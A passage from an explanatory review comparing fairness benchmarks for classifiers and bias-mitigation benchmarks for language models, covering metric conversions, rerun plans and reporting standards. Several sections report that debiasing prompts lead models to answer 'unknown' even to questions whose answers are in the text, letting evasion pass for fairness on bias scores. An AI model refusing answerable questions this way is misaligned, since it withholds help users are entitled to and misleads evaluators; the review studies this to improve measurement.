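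*Scores.* FFB has no gap in average scores, but it has the area between the two groups' score distributions, which is 2.35 points by sex. The gap in average scores can't be larger than this area. If the model's average score is close to the true share with insurance, 0.367, the violation on ABCFair's scale is at most:

0.0235 × 0.56 / 0.367 ≈ 0.036

ABCFair's figure is 0.046, so the baselines are closer on scores than on decisions.

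*Equal opportunity.* Mistakes are easiest to make here because the published figures nearly match, although FFB's describes decisions and ABCFair's describes scores. FFB's gap in true positive rates by sex is 1.52 points. The calculation above implies an overall true positive rate of about 43%, which makes the converted violation about 0.02. ABCFair reports 0.021 for its baseline. FFB's number should be compared with ABCFair's violation on decisions, which isn't in the paper, though a script in the code can print it.

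### A task that one team rejects and the other features

Han and colleagues marked this task as unsuitable for testing fairness methods because its gaps are small, but Defrance and colleagues based their results tables on it.

FFB and ABCFair disagree less than they seem to. The conclusion about FFB's version of the data applies to two sexes and two racial groups, probably in one state. ABCFair adds age, keeps more racial groups and covers the whole country. In ABCFair, the baseline's worst violation across sex, race and age is 0.50 when measured on decisions, which leaves plenty to reduce.

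With only two groups, though, ABCFair's results support Han and colleagues. The baseline's violation on scores is 0.046, so it already meets the loosest limit of 0.05. Under that limit, seven of the ten methods have an AUC of 81.2% or 81.3%, the same as the baseline. This shows that they barely affect AUC, but hardly tests whether they can remove unfairness. On decisions, FFB's baseline would meet ABCFair's loosest limit, 0.10, without any fairness method, and would only just miss the middle one, 0.05.

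The rows of ABCFair's tables that FFB might match are the least informative. FFB has no counterpart to the harder tests, which involve several attributes or combined groups.

### Which cells can be merged

| Result | Decision | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline accuracy and AUC | compare directly | only as a description of two different datasets |
| Uncertainty of baseline accuracy | convert | divide FFB's standard deviation by √10, which turns 0.18 into 0.06 |
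| Baseline demographic parity, decisions | convert | only if ABCFair's two groups turn out to be the sexes or FFB's racial groups |
| Baseline demographic parity, scores | convert to an upper limit | same condition |
| Baseline equal opportunity, decisions | convert | same condition, and ABCFair's value has to come from its results script |
| LAFTR and Prejudice Remover | rerun | different people, features and training |
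| A method found in only one suite, such as HSIC, against the other suite's methods | rerun | no common conditions |
| Equalized odds | leave out | ABCFair doesn't report it |
| Several attributes, or combined groups | leave out | FFB tests one attribute with two groups |

The shared code doesn't make the LAFTR and Prejudice Remover cells comparable. It removes only one possible difference, the implementation, and may not remove it entirely, because FFB's methods are written for two groups and ABCFair runs these two methods on many more groups.

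FFB's missing results for the two methods probably do exist. Han and colleagues link to public logs of 1,902 LAFTR runs and 2,850 Prejudice Remover runs on tabular data. They tested 19 combinations of tabular dataset and sensitive attribute, with ten runs for each setting, so the insurance task by sex should have about 100 LAFTR runs and 150 for Prejudice Remover. (The list of logs labels both methods "ERM", FFB's name for the baseline, so the names of the logs are a better guide.)

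With those logs, a reader could average the runs at each fairness strength, convert the violations and find the best accuracy under each of ABCFair's limits. The results still wouldn't belong in ABCFair's columns, but they could be used to check whether the two methods rank in the same order. In ABCFair, Prejudice Remover does better than LAFTR when there are two groups. It meets the 0.05 limit on decisions with no loss of accuracy, while LAFTR has no setting that meets it. Under the strictest limit on scores, Prejudice Remover's AUC is 81.2% and LAFTR's is 65.4%. If Prejudice Remover also leads in FFB's logs, its advantage holds despite changes in data, encoding and network. If LAFTR leads, there would be no way to tell which of those changes reversed the order.

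### The smallest rerun

Five training runs would explain much of the difference between the baselines. Each would train ABCFair's unmitigated baseline on a different random split of the 2018 California data alone, keeping its encoding, network and training settings. If the AUC fell to about 75%, the difference would come mainly from the data. If it stayed near 81%, FFB's encoding or training would be the likely cause. Recording the rate of positive predictions for each sex would also make it possible to compute both suites' fairness formulas exactly.

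Connecting the two benchmarks' results for LAFTR and Prejudice Remover would take 60 more runs, with six strengths per method on the same five California splits. LAFTR would use the six strengths that both teams tried (0.1, 0.3, 1, 2, 3 and 5), and Prejudice Remover would use six of FFB's strengths. An average run of either method took between six and seven minutes of GPU time in FFB's logs, so the added GPU time should be modest even with ABCFair's longer training. A reader could then compare the results with FFB's logs to see how much the change of pipeline shifts the results for the baseline and each of the two methods.

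If all three shifted by about the same amount, it would be reasonable to guess roughly where HSIC, which only FFB includes, would fall among ABCFair's methods. If they shifted by different amounts, HSIC would need its own runs in ABCFair. Five strengths and five splits make only 25 runs, so if the only goal is to add HSIC to ABCFair's table, it makes more sense to do those and skip the other 60.

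The insurance task is good enough for the five baseline runs but a poor choice for the method runs, because the violation to remove is only about 0.05 by sex and varies by about 0.015 between runs. The income task, which both suites also include, would be better. On that task, FFB's baseline has a demographic parity gap of 9.1 points by sex, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

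## Comparing bias mitigation methods for language models

FFB and ABCFair both test classifiers, which give each person a yes or a no. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, produces sentences instead, so there are no approval rates to compare. Researchers must first decide what counts as a biased sentence, and their choice can change which method looks best.

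### Likelihoods, answers and conversations

Researchers can measure bias from the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, without having it write anything. StereoSet, a dataset from 2021, pairs a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" with a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one. The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotypical continuation a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, and the ideal score is 50.

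Another approach is to ask the model questions. BBQ, from 2022, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one of them, someone who jogs and someone who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model has to say who is productive. The question is ambiguous because nothing in the text answers it, so the correct choice is "unknown". In the disambiguated questions, the text gives the answer.

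The third approach is to judge free responses. FairMT-Bench has 10,195 conversations of five turns each, and a judge decides whether the model's last reply is biased.

Most methods for reducing bias either change the prompt or train the model further. Some alter the model's internal calculations while it runs or edit a few of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### BiasFreeBench

In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) checked how seven earlier papers had evaluated the methods they proposed. The table lists each paper by its method, and "Structured prompts" refers to the paper by Furniturewala and colleagues.

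| Method | Compared with both prompting and training methods | Measured bias in the model's responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAMA | yes | no |
| Structured prompts | no | no |
| BiasDPO | no | yes |
| FAST | yes | no |
| BiasEdit | yes | no |
| FairSteer | no | yes |
| Self-Debiasing | no | yes |

None of the seven did both. Xu and colleagues therefore ran eight methods under the same conditions:

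| Method | Type | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Awareness | prompt | adds a warning about bias to the question |
| Self-Reflection | prompt | has the model check its first answer for bias and answer again |
| Self-Help | prompt | has the model rewrite the prompt to remove bias, then answer the new version |
| Chain-of-Thought | prompt | asks for step-by-step reasoning that avoids bias |
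| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | training | trains the model on anti-stereotypical responses |
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | training | trains it to favour anti-stereotypical responses over stereotypical ones |
| Safe RLHF | training | trains it to be helpful while limiting harmful responses |
| Task Vector | training | trains a biased copy, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model |

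The methods were tested on seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-4o mini. Only the prompting methods were tested on GPT-4o mini, and Safe RLHF was not tested on the two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The training data for SFT, DPO and Task Vector came from StereoSet.

For BBQ, they used only the ambiguous questions and left "unknown" out of the options, so the model saw two people and an instruction to choose one. It could still reply that it couldn't tell. GPT-4o mini then sorted each reply as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or unknown, three times, and the majority decided. The Bias-Free Score is:

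(anti-stereotypical + unknown) / (stereotypical + anti-stereotypical + unknown)

The FairMT-Bench score is the share of replies judged unbiased, with refusals counted as unbiased. The judgment combines one vote each from GPT-4o mini, Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API. The last two check for unsafe or toxic text, so a politely worded stereotype could pass both.

Four graduate students each checked 100 judgments per test set. They agreed with every BBQ judgment and 94% of the FairMT-Bench judgments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.7 on FairMT-Bench.

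### The best method on one test is the worst on the other

These are the Bias-Free Scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Self-Help | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Chain-of-Thought | 82.8% | 94.4% |
| Task Vector | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Self-Reflection | 82.7% | 83.0% |
| DPO | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Self-Awareness | 52.6% | 89.2% |
| SFT | 52.1% | 82.1% |
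| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | 88.7% |

Self-Help ranks first of eight methods on BBQ and last on FairMT-Bench, where its two-point gain is small compared with the judges' 6% disagreement with humans. Self-Awareness barely changes the BBQ score but ranks second on FairMT-Bench. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.29, so for this model, a method's rank on one does not reliably predict its rank on the other.

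Xu and colleagues suggest that Self-Help struggles with long conversations because rewriting them coherently is hard and can change what the user asked. It also used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on BBQ than Self-Awareness did, 6.9 million compared with 1.2 million.

Some findings are similar on both test sets. Chain-of-Thought has the highest score for all seven models on FairMT-Bench and for five of them on BBQ. Prompting methods score higher on average than training methods for every model on both test sets. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the scores of prompting methods rose with model size, while those of training methods stayed about level.

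The BBQ score for SFT on Mistral shouldn't go into any table because the reported figures conflict. It is 81.17% in the main results, about the same as the unmitigated model, but 41.17% in an appendix. The published rates of unknown and anti-stereotypical answers add up to 11.56%, which matches neither score.

### A model that never answers scores 100%

The Bias-Free Score counts "unknown" and anti-stereotypical answers as equally good. A model that declines every question therefore scores 100%, and so does one that always picks the person who defies the stereotype, even though that is also a bias. A model that picks a person at random scores 50%.

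Xu and colleagues publish enough detail to separate the kinds of answer. The last column below shows, among the answers in which Llama-3.1 picked someone, the share that were stereotypical.

| Method | Unknown | Anti-stereotypical | Stereotypical | Stereotypical share of picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.6% | 27.8% | 47.6% | 63% |
| Self-Help | 93.2% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Chain-of-Thought | 70.3% | 12.6% | 17.2% | 58% |
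| Self-Reflection | 66.2% | 16.5% | 17.3% | 51% |
| SFT | 12.8% | 39.4% | 47.9% | 55% |

Self-Help's 43-point gain comes entirely from declining more often. When the model did pick someone, it chose the stereotype about as often as before. SFT moved the picks closer to an even split but halved the "unknown" answers, so its Bias-Free Score shows no benefit. The last column may overstate the bias that remains under Self-Help, because only 7% of questions still got a pick, and these may be the ones where the model's bias is strongest.

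BBQ's own bias score for ambiguous questions has a similar weakness. It is the stereotypical share of all answers minus the anti-stereotypical share, and Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that it is a product:

bias score = share of questions answered × (2 × stereotypical share of those answers − 1)

A model that declines every question gets a perfect score, because the first factor is zero. Li and colleagues tested steering, which removes a direction associated with stereotypes from a model's internal calculations. On questions about religion, steering barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's score, from 0.075 to 0.072. But the share of questions the model answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, so the second factor must have risen from about 0.09 to 0.15. The answers it did give had become more stereotypical, but the extra "unknown" answers offset this in the score. Steering doesn't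 always have this effect. On Llama-3.2-3B, the answer rate hardly changed, and stereotypical answers to disambiguated questions became less common in all six categories tested.

BBQ's bias score *s* converts to the Bias-Free Score as (1 + *a* − *s*) / 2, where *a* is the share of "unknown" answers. For Llama-3.1 without any mitigation method, this gives (1 + 0.246 − 0.198) / 2 = 0.524, which matches the published score. A converted score belongs in the same column only if both studies offered the same answer options.

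### Questions that do have an answer

"Unknown" is the correct answer to ambiguous questions, so Self-Help may have made Llama-3.1 suitably careful rather than evasive. Checking this also requires the model's accuracy on disambiguated questions, which a careful model would answer and an evasive one would still decline. Xu and colleagues left these questions out because the extra facts make a model rely less on its stereotypes, and because most other bias datasets have no equivalent. Both reasons make sense for measuring stereotypes, but without these questions the benchmark lacks the best check on evasion.

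Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, ran that check on three prompting methods. The table shows two of their clearest cases. "Suffix" means adding a short phrase to the prompt, and the last column is the plain average of the other two.

| Model and method | Correct on ambiguous questions | Correct on disambiguated questions | Average |
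| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any model that always declines | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 35.9% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Suffix | 90.0% | 17.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, none | 78.6% | 89.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chain-of-Thought | 98.0% | 71.5% | 84.7% |

With the suffix, Mistral answered "unknown" to 77% of the questions whose answers were in the text, so it behaved nearly like a model that always declines. The gains and losses were more balanced for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and whether the gains justify the losses depends on how often users ask questions that have an answer.

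Yang and colleagues also tested Mistral without the "unknown" option. With the suffix, the share of stereotypical answers to ambiguous questions fell from 58% to 51%, but the share of wrong answers to disambiguated questions rose from 12% to 30%. The simplest explanation for both changes is that the suffix made the model answer more at random, which reduces bias but also makes the model less useful.

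StereoSet results support the same conclusion. When Mistral chose among StereoSet's three continuations, the suffix increased how often it chose the unrelated one from 11% to 29%.

They conclude that prompt-based debiasing is often superficial. Their results support this for the suffix and partly for Chain-of-Thought, but reprompting, which resembles Self-Reflection, had a different effect. On Llama-2-7B, reprompting lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions from 44.9% to 34.5% and raised it on disambiguated ones from 44.0% to 55.1%, whereas more evasive answers would have moved both accuracies in the opposite direction.

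### Less of one bias, more of another

A method aimed at one kind of bias can also affect others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models. One method changed the prompt, one (BiasEdit) edited weights, and two removed a "bias direction" from the model's internal calculations. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four kinds, giving 160 measurements of the targeted bias and 480 of the others.

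They scored the results with StereoSet's combined measure, ICAT:

ICAT = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

The language score is the percentage of examples in which the model rates at least one of the two meaningful continuations above the unrelated one. ICAT improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly on untargeted biases in 31.5%.

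ICAT also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so the second figure doesn't mean that other biases grew in 31.5% of cases. If a method improves the stereotype score from 60 to 55 but lowers the language score from 90 to 75, ICAT drops from 72 to 67.5 even though the model is less biased. One percentage counts improvements and the other counts deteriorations, so they don't show whether side effects were harmful more often than helpful.

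BiasEdit reduced the targeted bias, as measured by the stereotype score alone, in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for the debiasing prompt and 42.5% and 35% for the two methods that remove a direction. BiasEdit may have had an advantage, since Chand and colleagues seem to have trained it on some of the StereoSet examples they used for testing. They also counted any drop in the score as a success, even below 50, where a model favours anti-stereotypes.

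Religion had the largest side effects in both directions. Chand and colleagues suggest that models associate religion closely with race, gender and profession, but also note that StereoSet has few examples for it. With only 78 religion examples, changing one moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

Training a model to reduce one kind of bias can also reduce others. Xu and colleagues found that DPO trained only on gender examples did about as well across BBQ's nine kinds of bias as DPO trained on every kind in StereoSet. The two studies used different methods and measures, and a model that learns to say "unknown" more often will improve on every kind of bias in BBQ, so their results don't contradict each other. The evidence for side effects is strong enough that a results table for a method aimed at gender bias should include columns for other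 kinds of bias.

### Results on newer models

The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Most have eight billion parameters (weights) or fewer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are several generations behind. Studies from 2026 include somewhat newer and larger models, but most of these still have public weights.

Prompts meant to reduce bias can still make models evade questions. *BiasTrace* (2026) tested Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and reports error rates of at most 2.3% on BBQ's ambiguous questions. On disambiguated questions, these prompts raised Qwen3-14B's error rate from 11% to 29%, mostly through "unknown" answers. GPT-OSS-120B's error rate stayed between 10% and 12% whatever the prompt.

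Errors that rare leave a mitigation method almost no room to improve results on the ambiguous questions. Yet in BiasFreeBench, Qwen3-8B had a Bias-Free Score of only 50% without any mitigation method, probably because Xu and colleagues didn't offer "unknown" as an option. A table that merges two "BBQ" columns therefore has to show whether the models could choose "unknown".

In an even starker example from *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), adding a "safety" constitution, a list of written principles, to the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 25.7% to 92.4% but lowered it on disambiguated ones from 86.9% to 48.8%. A model trained with the paper's own method and then given a "harmful" constitution scored 98.2% on ambiguous questions and 10.8% on disambiguated ones. Its bias score on the ambiguous questions was almost zero, so it would look like the fairest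 model in the comparison if judged on those questions alone.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning et al., 2026) seems to contradict the good results for Chain-of-Thought. The study tested ten models, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, by having them choose between two options and measuring how much more often each model chose the stereotypical one. On BBQ's gender questions, this gap rose from 2 points when GPT-OSS-120B answered directly to 23 when it reasoned first. For Qwen3.5-27B on StereoSet, it rose from 22 to 58.

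Differences in the prompts explain much of the disagreement. Marcuzzi and colleagues told the models to "reason step by step" and choose A or B, while Xu and colleagues told them to reason "in a way that avoids" bias and accepted a refusal. Both call their method Chain-of-Thought, but only Xu and colleagues' version is a fairness method, so the two don't belong in the same table row.

When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" as an option, most of the models chose it for more than 90% of BBQ's gender questions, but none chose it for more than 20% of StereoSet's. The models may have learned to recognise questions like BBQ's as traps. But the StereoSet task was to pick the more unusual of two associations, and a model can identify a stereotype as common without endorsing it, so a large gap on StereoSet is weaker evidence of bias than one on BBQ.

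Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons in *Debias It Yourself*. They tested eleven earlier methods and several versions of their own on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B, using five bias benchmarks. Their method has the model revise its first answer using techniques from research on human prejudice, such as imagining someone who defies the stereotype. Two versions with this revision step took the top two places on all three models, while training without it gave only modest gains. This fits the earlier finding that prompting works better than training.

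The ranking has the weaknesses of any average rank. For example, the list includes several versions of one method, which can affect how the other methods rank. The ranking also gives a perfect BBQ score to a model that always declines to answer. Raj and colleagues partly address this by also testing reasoning. They found that two of the earlier methods, DebiasLLMs and BiasEdit, reached low bias only with much worse reasoning. But the reasoning tests cover everyday cause and effect and school science, so a model that declines only when a question mentions a social group would pass them. Testing on BBQ's disambiguated questions would reveal this problem.

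## What to standardise and what to report

Some questions left open in earlier sections, such as which attribute defines ABCFair's two groups, would take minutes to answer with the right files. Benchmark authors can prevent most of these problems by fixing some choices in advance and publishing a record of the rest, starting with the data.

### Data and splits

A dataset's name and a description of how it was cleaned are not enough to identify which version was used. In *Where to Intervene?*, a July 2026 benchmark on private synthetic data, Angelozzi and Arcolezi use a version of Adult with 47,621 people, which matches none of the versions in FFB, FairGround or Biswas and Rajan's study. They say they removed everyone with a missing value, but that should leave about 45,200 people. Adult's original files mark missing values with a question mark, which software can mistake for an ordinary category,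 so their code may have kept some incomplete rows. Their version of the ACS income task covers only Utah and sets the income cutoff at the median, about $38,000, instead of $50,000.

Benchmark authors should therefore publish the code that turns the raw file into the model's inputs, along with a checksum of the processed data. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if any value changes. Readers can still use row counts and group sizes for a rough check without running any code.

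For each run, authors should also list which rows were in the training, validation and test sets. A random seed is less reliable, because the same seed can produce a different split if the row order or software changes.

These lists also show how much data each method used. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained on 60% of the records and used another 20% to calibrate the post-processing methods, which therefore had a third more data than the others. The calibration records were also real, while the training records were synthetic. Post-processing still did best when they repeated the experiment with synthetic calibration records, but it still had a third more data.

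### Individual predictions

The most useful file to publish has one line per person and run, with a row number, the model's score and its decision. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) recommends releasing results at this level for every run and validation split. It cites a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully reported their results. One reason is that preparing the files takes work and earns little credit. Researchers also worry that others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up findings first.

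Storage is rarely an obstacle. For 250 runs with 200,000 test records each, the scores would take about 200 megabytes. With public datasets, row numbers are enough to look up each person's group, so the file doesn't need anyone's race or age. For a language model, the file should contain the full replies and every judge's label.

With these predictions, anyone can apply a different fairness formula, combine the groups differently or calculate uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a face classifier that was 90% accurate overall but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If researchers also publish scores for the validation set, others can use them to choose new cutoffs, including the group cutoffs that unprocessing needs, and test them properly.

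Published predictions can't correct for differences in training, however. If FFB and ABCFair both released predictions for the public insurance task, a reader could select the Californians in ABCFair's test set and apply the same formula to both suites' predictions. If each suite had tested a random 20% of its data, about 5,500 of FFB's 138,554 people would be in both test sets, so the reader could compare predictions for the same individuals. But ABCFair's model would still have been trained on data from the whole country, with different columns and a different network. The predictions would show how much the results differ, but not which of these causes was responsible. They also can't show how a method would perform at a fairness strength that nobody ran.

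### Formulas and tuning budgets

In FairGround's results, "EOD" stands for equalized odds difference, but the formula that Simson and colleagues print covers only true positive rates. Angelozzi and Arcolezi use "EOD" for equal opportunity difference, and their formula differs from FairGround's only in sign when there are two groups. If FairGround's code follows its printed formula, the two columns are comparable even though the metrics have different names.

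A results table needs to give each fairness metric's formula as well as its name, and to state which outcome is positive and which groups the formula compares. Reporting each group's size, approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for every run would be even more useful.

Before seeing any test results, authors should set the tuning budget for each method, including the baseline, and the rule and data they will use to choose a winner.

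"Default settings" is rarely a full description. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used the defaults for two of their three types of base model, but tuned logistic regression because its default results were poor. They also tuned their two in-processing methods to check whether the defaults had hurt their performance. Tuning improved some results, but post-processing still did better overall. This is a good way to handle a doubtful choice, because readers can see the results with and without the extra tuning.

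### Baselines, curves, failures and spread

The results should include the unmitigated baseline for every base model and split. They should also include every operating point, not just the best ones, so that readers can draw the Pareto front themselves and see the points that aren't on it.

Authors should also include a table of how many runs they attempted, completed and excluded. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight methods on four main datasets, with three base models, 12 privacy levels and 20 seeds. That makes 23,040 possible comparisons between a model with a fairness method and one without, but their statistical test includes 20,998. The other 2,042 may have failed, or the design may have excluded them. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report that Learning Fair Representations sometimes produced data with only one outcome, but describe these failures as rare.

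They calculated 95% confidence intervals but left the widest out of the charts to keep the charts readable. Readers need those intervals most, so they belong in a table if they don't fit in a chart.

Papers should report the number of independent datasets beside any p-value. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ for reductions in two of their three fairness gaps, but their 20,998 comparisons come from only four datasets. If each dataset counted once, a sign test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.0625 for a method that helped on all four. Their results are strong evidence that these two gaps shrink on the four datasets, but much weaker evidence that they would shrink on another dataset.

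### Shared reference runs

Even when two suites report everything, their results may differ for reasons nobody can identify. Researchers could address this by routinely running a few of the same methods under both suites' conditions, as proposed for FFB and ABCFair.

A sensible reference set would include the unmitigated baseline and one method from each stage, because a new network may affect in-processing methods more than others. Reweighing, Exponentiated Gradient and equalized odds post-processing would be suitable, since AIF360 has code for all three. Each suite would run the same versions on two or three of the same datasets. In this invented example, the three methods and a new one all meet the same fairness limit:

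| | Accuracy in suite 1 | Accuracy in suite 2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmitigated baseline | 86.0% | 83.0% | 3.0 |
| Reweighing | 85.0% | 82.1% | 2.9 |
| Exponentiated Gradient | 84.2% | 81.0% | 3.2 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 84.8% | 81.9% | 2.9 |
| New method | 85.2% | not run | – |

The differences are all close to three points, so the new method would probably reach about 82.2% in suite 2. That estimate is too close to Reweighing's 82.1% to tell which method is better. If the differences had ranged from one point to five, the estimate would be anywhere from 80.2% to 84.2%, and the new method could come first or last. An estimate like this can help researchers decide whether a rerun is worthwhile, but it shouldn't appear in a results table as a score.

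Reference runs can also help catch mistakes. Someone who installs a suite can first try to reproduce its reference scores, and if the new scores are far outside the published spread, something is wrong with the setup.

### BiMi Sheets

Three existing tools already do parts of this work. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, propose a standard information sheet for fairness methods. Three of them also created ABCFair. The sheet has six sections:

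1. Metadata, such as the method's name, version and licence.
2. What the method does, and for which tasks and types of data.
3. Where it acts in the pipeline, and which models it works with.
4. Which fairness notion it targets, which kinds of sensitive attribute it accepts, and whether it guarantees fairness.
5. The programming language, compatible packages and other practical limits.
6. The datasets on which someone has tested it.

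Each sheet describes one version of one implementation, so that readers do not confuse the software with the general idea behind it. The entry on guarantees helps with planning a comparison because it shows whether users can adjust how strongly the method enforces fairness, and so trace a trade-off curve.

To show the need for such sheets, Defrance and colleagues searched the online documentation of 20 method implementations from five toolkits for eight kinds of information. Counting the gaps in their table gives:

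| Information | Methods whose documentation lacks it |
| --- | --- |
| Kinds of sensitive attribute accepted | 13 |
| General approach | 5 |
| Whether it guarantees fairness | 5 |
| Compatible types of data | 4 |
| Fairness notion | 3 |
| Compatible models | 1 |
| Stage of the pipeline | 0 |
| Practical limits of the code | 0 |

AIF360 supplies 13 of the 20 methods, and these account for 28 of the 31 documentation gaps. Reweighing, one of the simplest methods, has the most gaps, with four. The documentation is probably harder to use than these counts suggest, because Defrance and colleagues counted information as present even when only an expert could work it out.

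The sheets describe methods well but do little to make scores comparable. Writers can label the dataset however they like, so "Bank" could still mean any of four files. Defrance and colleagues also suggest adding performance results so that readers can compare methods. Those results would come from different pipelines, so they would be hard to compare unless each sheet linked to a full record of the experiment.

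### FairGround and ABCFair

FairGround's Python package standardises the data by downloading each dataset from its original source, applying recorded cleaning steps and splitting the result. By default, it keeps only the commonly used columns, the sensitive attributes and the outcome. When a method needs yes/no inputs, it reduces each sensitive attribute to a majority and a minority group. Users can change these settings, and the project archives its releases so that others can use the same version.

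Few researchers can run every method on all 44 datasets, so Simson and colleagues wrote the algorithm behind their smaller, diverse collections. It compares scenarios by the rank correlation between the methods' score changes. This small invented example has four scenarios from four different datasets:

| | P | Q | R | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | – | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Q | 0.8 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 |
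| R | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | −0.2 |
| S | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | – |

The algorithm starts with S, which has the lowest average correlation with the others (−0.1). It then adds P, which has the lowest correlation with S, followed by R, whose average correlation with S and P is −0.05. Q's average correlation with these three is 0.43, so the algorithm stops before adding Q if the correlation limit is zero. It can also stop at a fixed number of scenarios. After each choice, it discards all other scenarios from the same dataset.

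With a limit of five scenarios, the algorithm selected two ACS tasks (public insurance and employment), heart disease, American mortgage applications and New York police stops. Other versions include only datasets with permissive licences, or at most one dataset per country.

The algorithm may favour noisy scenarios. If the methods barely change the scores in a scenario, their ranking there is nearly random and will correlate weakly with their rankings in most other scenarios. The heart disease dataset, the second one chosen, has only 303 people. Repeating the selection with scores from different seeds would show whether the same scenarios keep appearing. The choice also depends on the seven methods tested, so a new method might behave much the same across the whole collection.

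ABCFair mainly standardises measurement. Users choose the stage of intervention, the format of the sensitive attributes, the fairness notion, and whether to judge scores or decisions. The software measures every run in all the available formats, so a reader who cares about a different notion doesn't need to retrain the models. Defrance and colleagues built it around neural networks that share a training procedure, so its results are comparable with each other but not with results from other methods such as gradient boosting.

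The tools fit together fairly well:

| | BiMi Sheets | FairGround | ABCFair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version of the method | recorded | – | – |
| Data version and cleaning | dataset names only | fixed by default | fixed for six datasets |
| Splits | – | standard splits | one per random seed |
| Groups | formats the method accepts | fixed by default | three formats |
| Fairness formula | described for each method | – | fixed |
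| Base model and training | compatible models | – | shared neural network |

An author could load data with FairGround, measure results with ABCFair's formulas and describe each method in a BiMi Sheet. They would still have to set a tuning budget, count failed runs and arrange reference runs with other suites.

### Uptake and formal standards

Researchers show little sign of having adopted these tools. BiMi Sheets began with 24 sheets supplied by its creators, who describe wider adoption as an open challenge. Simson and colleagues' FairGround paper cites ABCFair but not BiMi Sheets. Angelozzi and Arcolezi cite none of the three tools and wrote their own code to clean Adult, COMPAS and the ACS income data. One study can't establish a trend, but theirs is the kind of benchmark the tools should help.

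All eight of their fairness methods, however, come from AIF360, as do the seven in FairGround's experiments. Standards would probably spread faster inside popular toolkits than on separate websites. Model cards, a standard description of trained models, became common partly because Hugging Face built them into its site. Defrance and colleagues likewise suggest that AIF360 and Fairlearn adopt BiMi Sheets.

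Two formal standards address bias, but neither's published scope mentions a protocol for comparing fairness methods. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, covers techniques for reducing bias throughout a system's life. IEEE 7003 (2024) centres on a document called a "Bias Profile" and covers how to choose validation data, communicate the limits of a system's intended use and manage users' expectations.

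### When a uniform pipeline handicaps a method

The obvious way to use these tools is to agree on a small core of datasets, splits, base models and formulas that every suite runs unchanged. Authors could then add variations, as long as they declare them. But a shared core may disadvantage methods that need a different setup.

Disparate Impact Remover is a good example. In *Where to Intervene?*, it barely reduced the gaps on private synthetic data and sometimes increased them. Angelozzi and Arcolezi blame their uniform pipeline, which didn't prepare the data as the method assumes. A likely problem is that they gave each category a number. The method shifts the values in each column, so if "nurse" is 6 and "plumber" is 8, it could move someone to 7, which may stand for an unrelated job.

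They didn't report a run with more suitable preparation, so their explanation remains untested. A declared variation could test it, provided the baseline gets the same preparation. The results might look like this:

| Demographic parity gap | Core preparation | Preparation suited to the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmitigated baseline | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 0.16 | 0.06 |

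In this invented case, the method reduces the gap by 0.01 in the core pipeline but by 0.09 with suitable preparation. That preparation alone reduces the gap by another 0.02. Without the second baseline, the full 0.11 reduction would seem to come from the method.

The core result would still be useful to someone whose data must stay in that form, but it would not show that the method doesn't work.

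### When everyone copies a bad default

A mistake in a shared package can affect many more papers than a mistake in a single benchmark. FairGround's printed example shows how easily this could happen. It fills in missing values before splitting the data, so the medians it uses come partly from the test records. It then splits the original table instead of the cleaned one, so anyone who copies the code could train on the wrong data.

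Defaults can also hide how a method treats smaller groups. If every suite reduced race to a majority and a minority group, no benchmark would show results for Native American defendants separately. Simson and colleagues say their defaults are a transparent starting point and not the right choice for every use, but many users will never change them.

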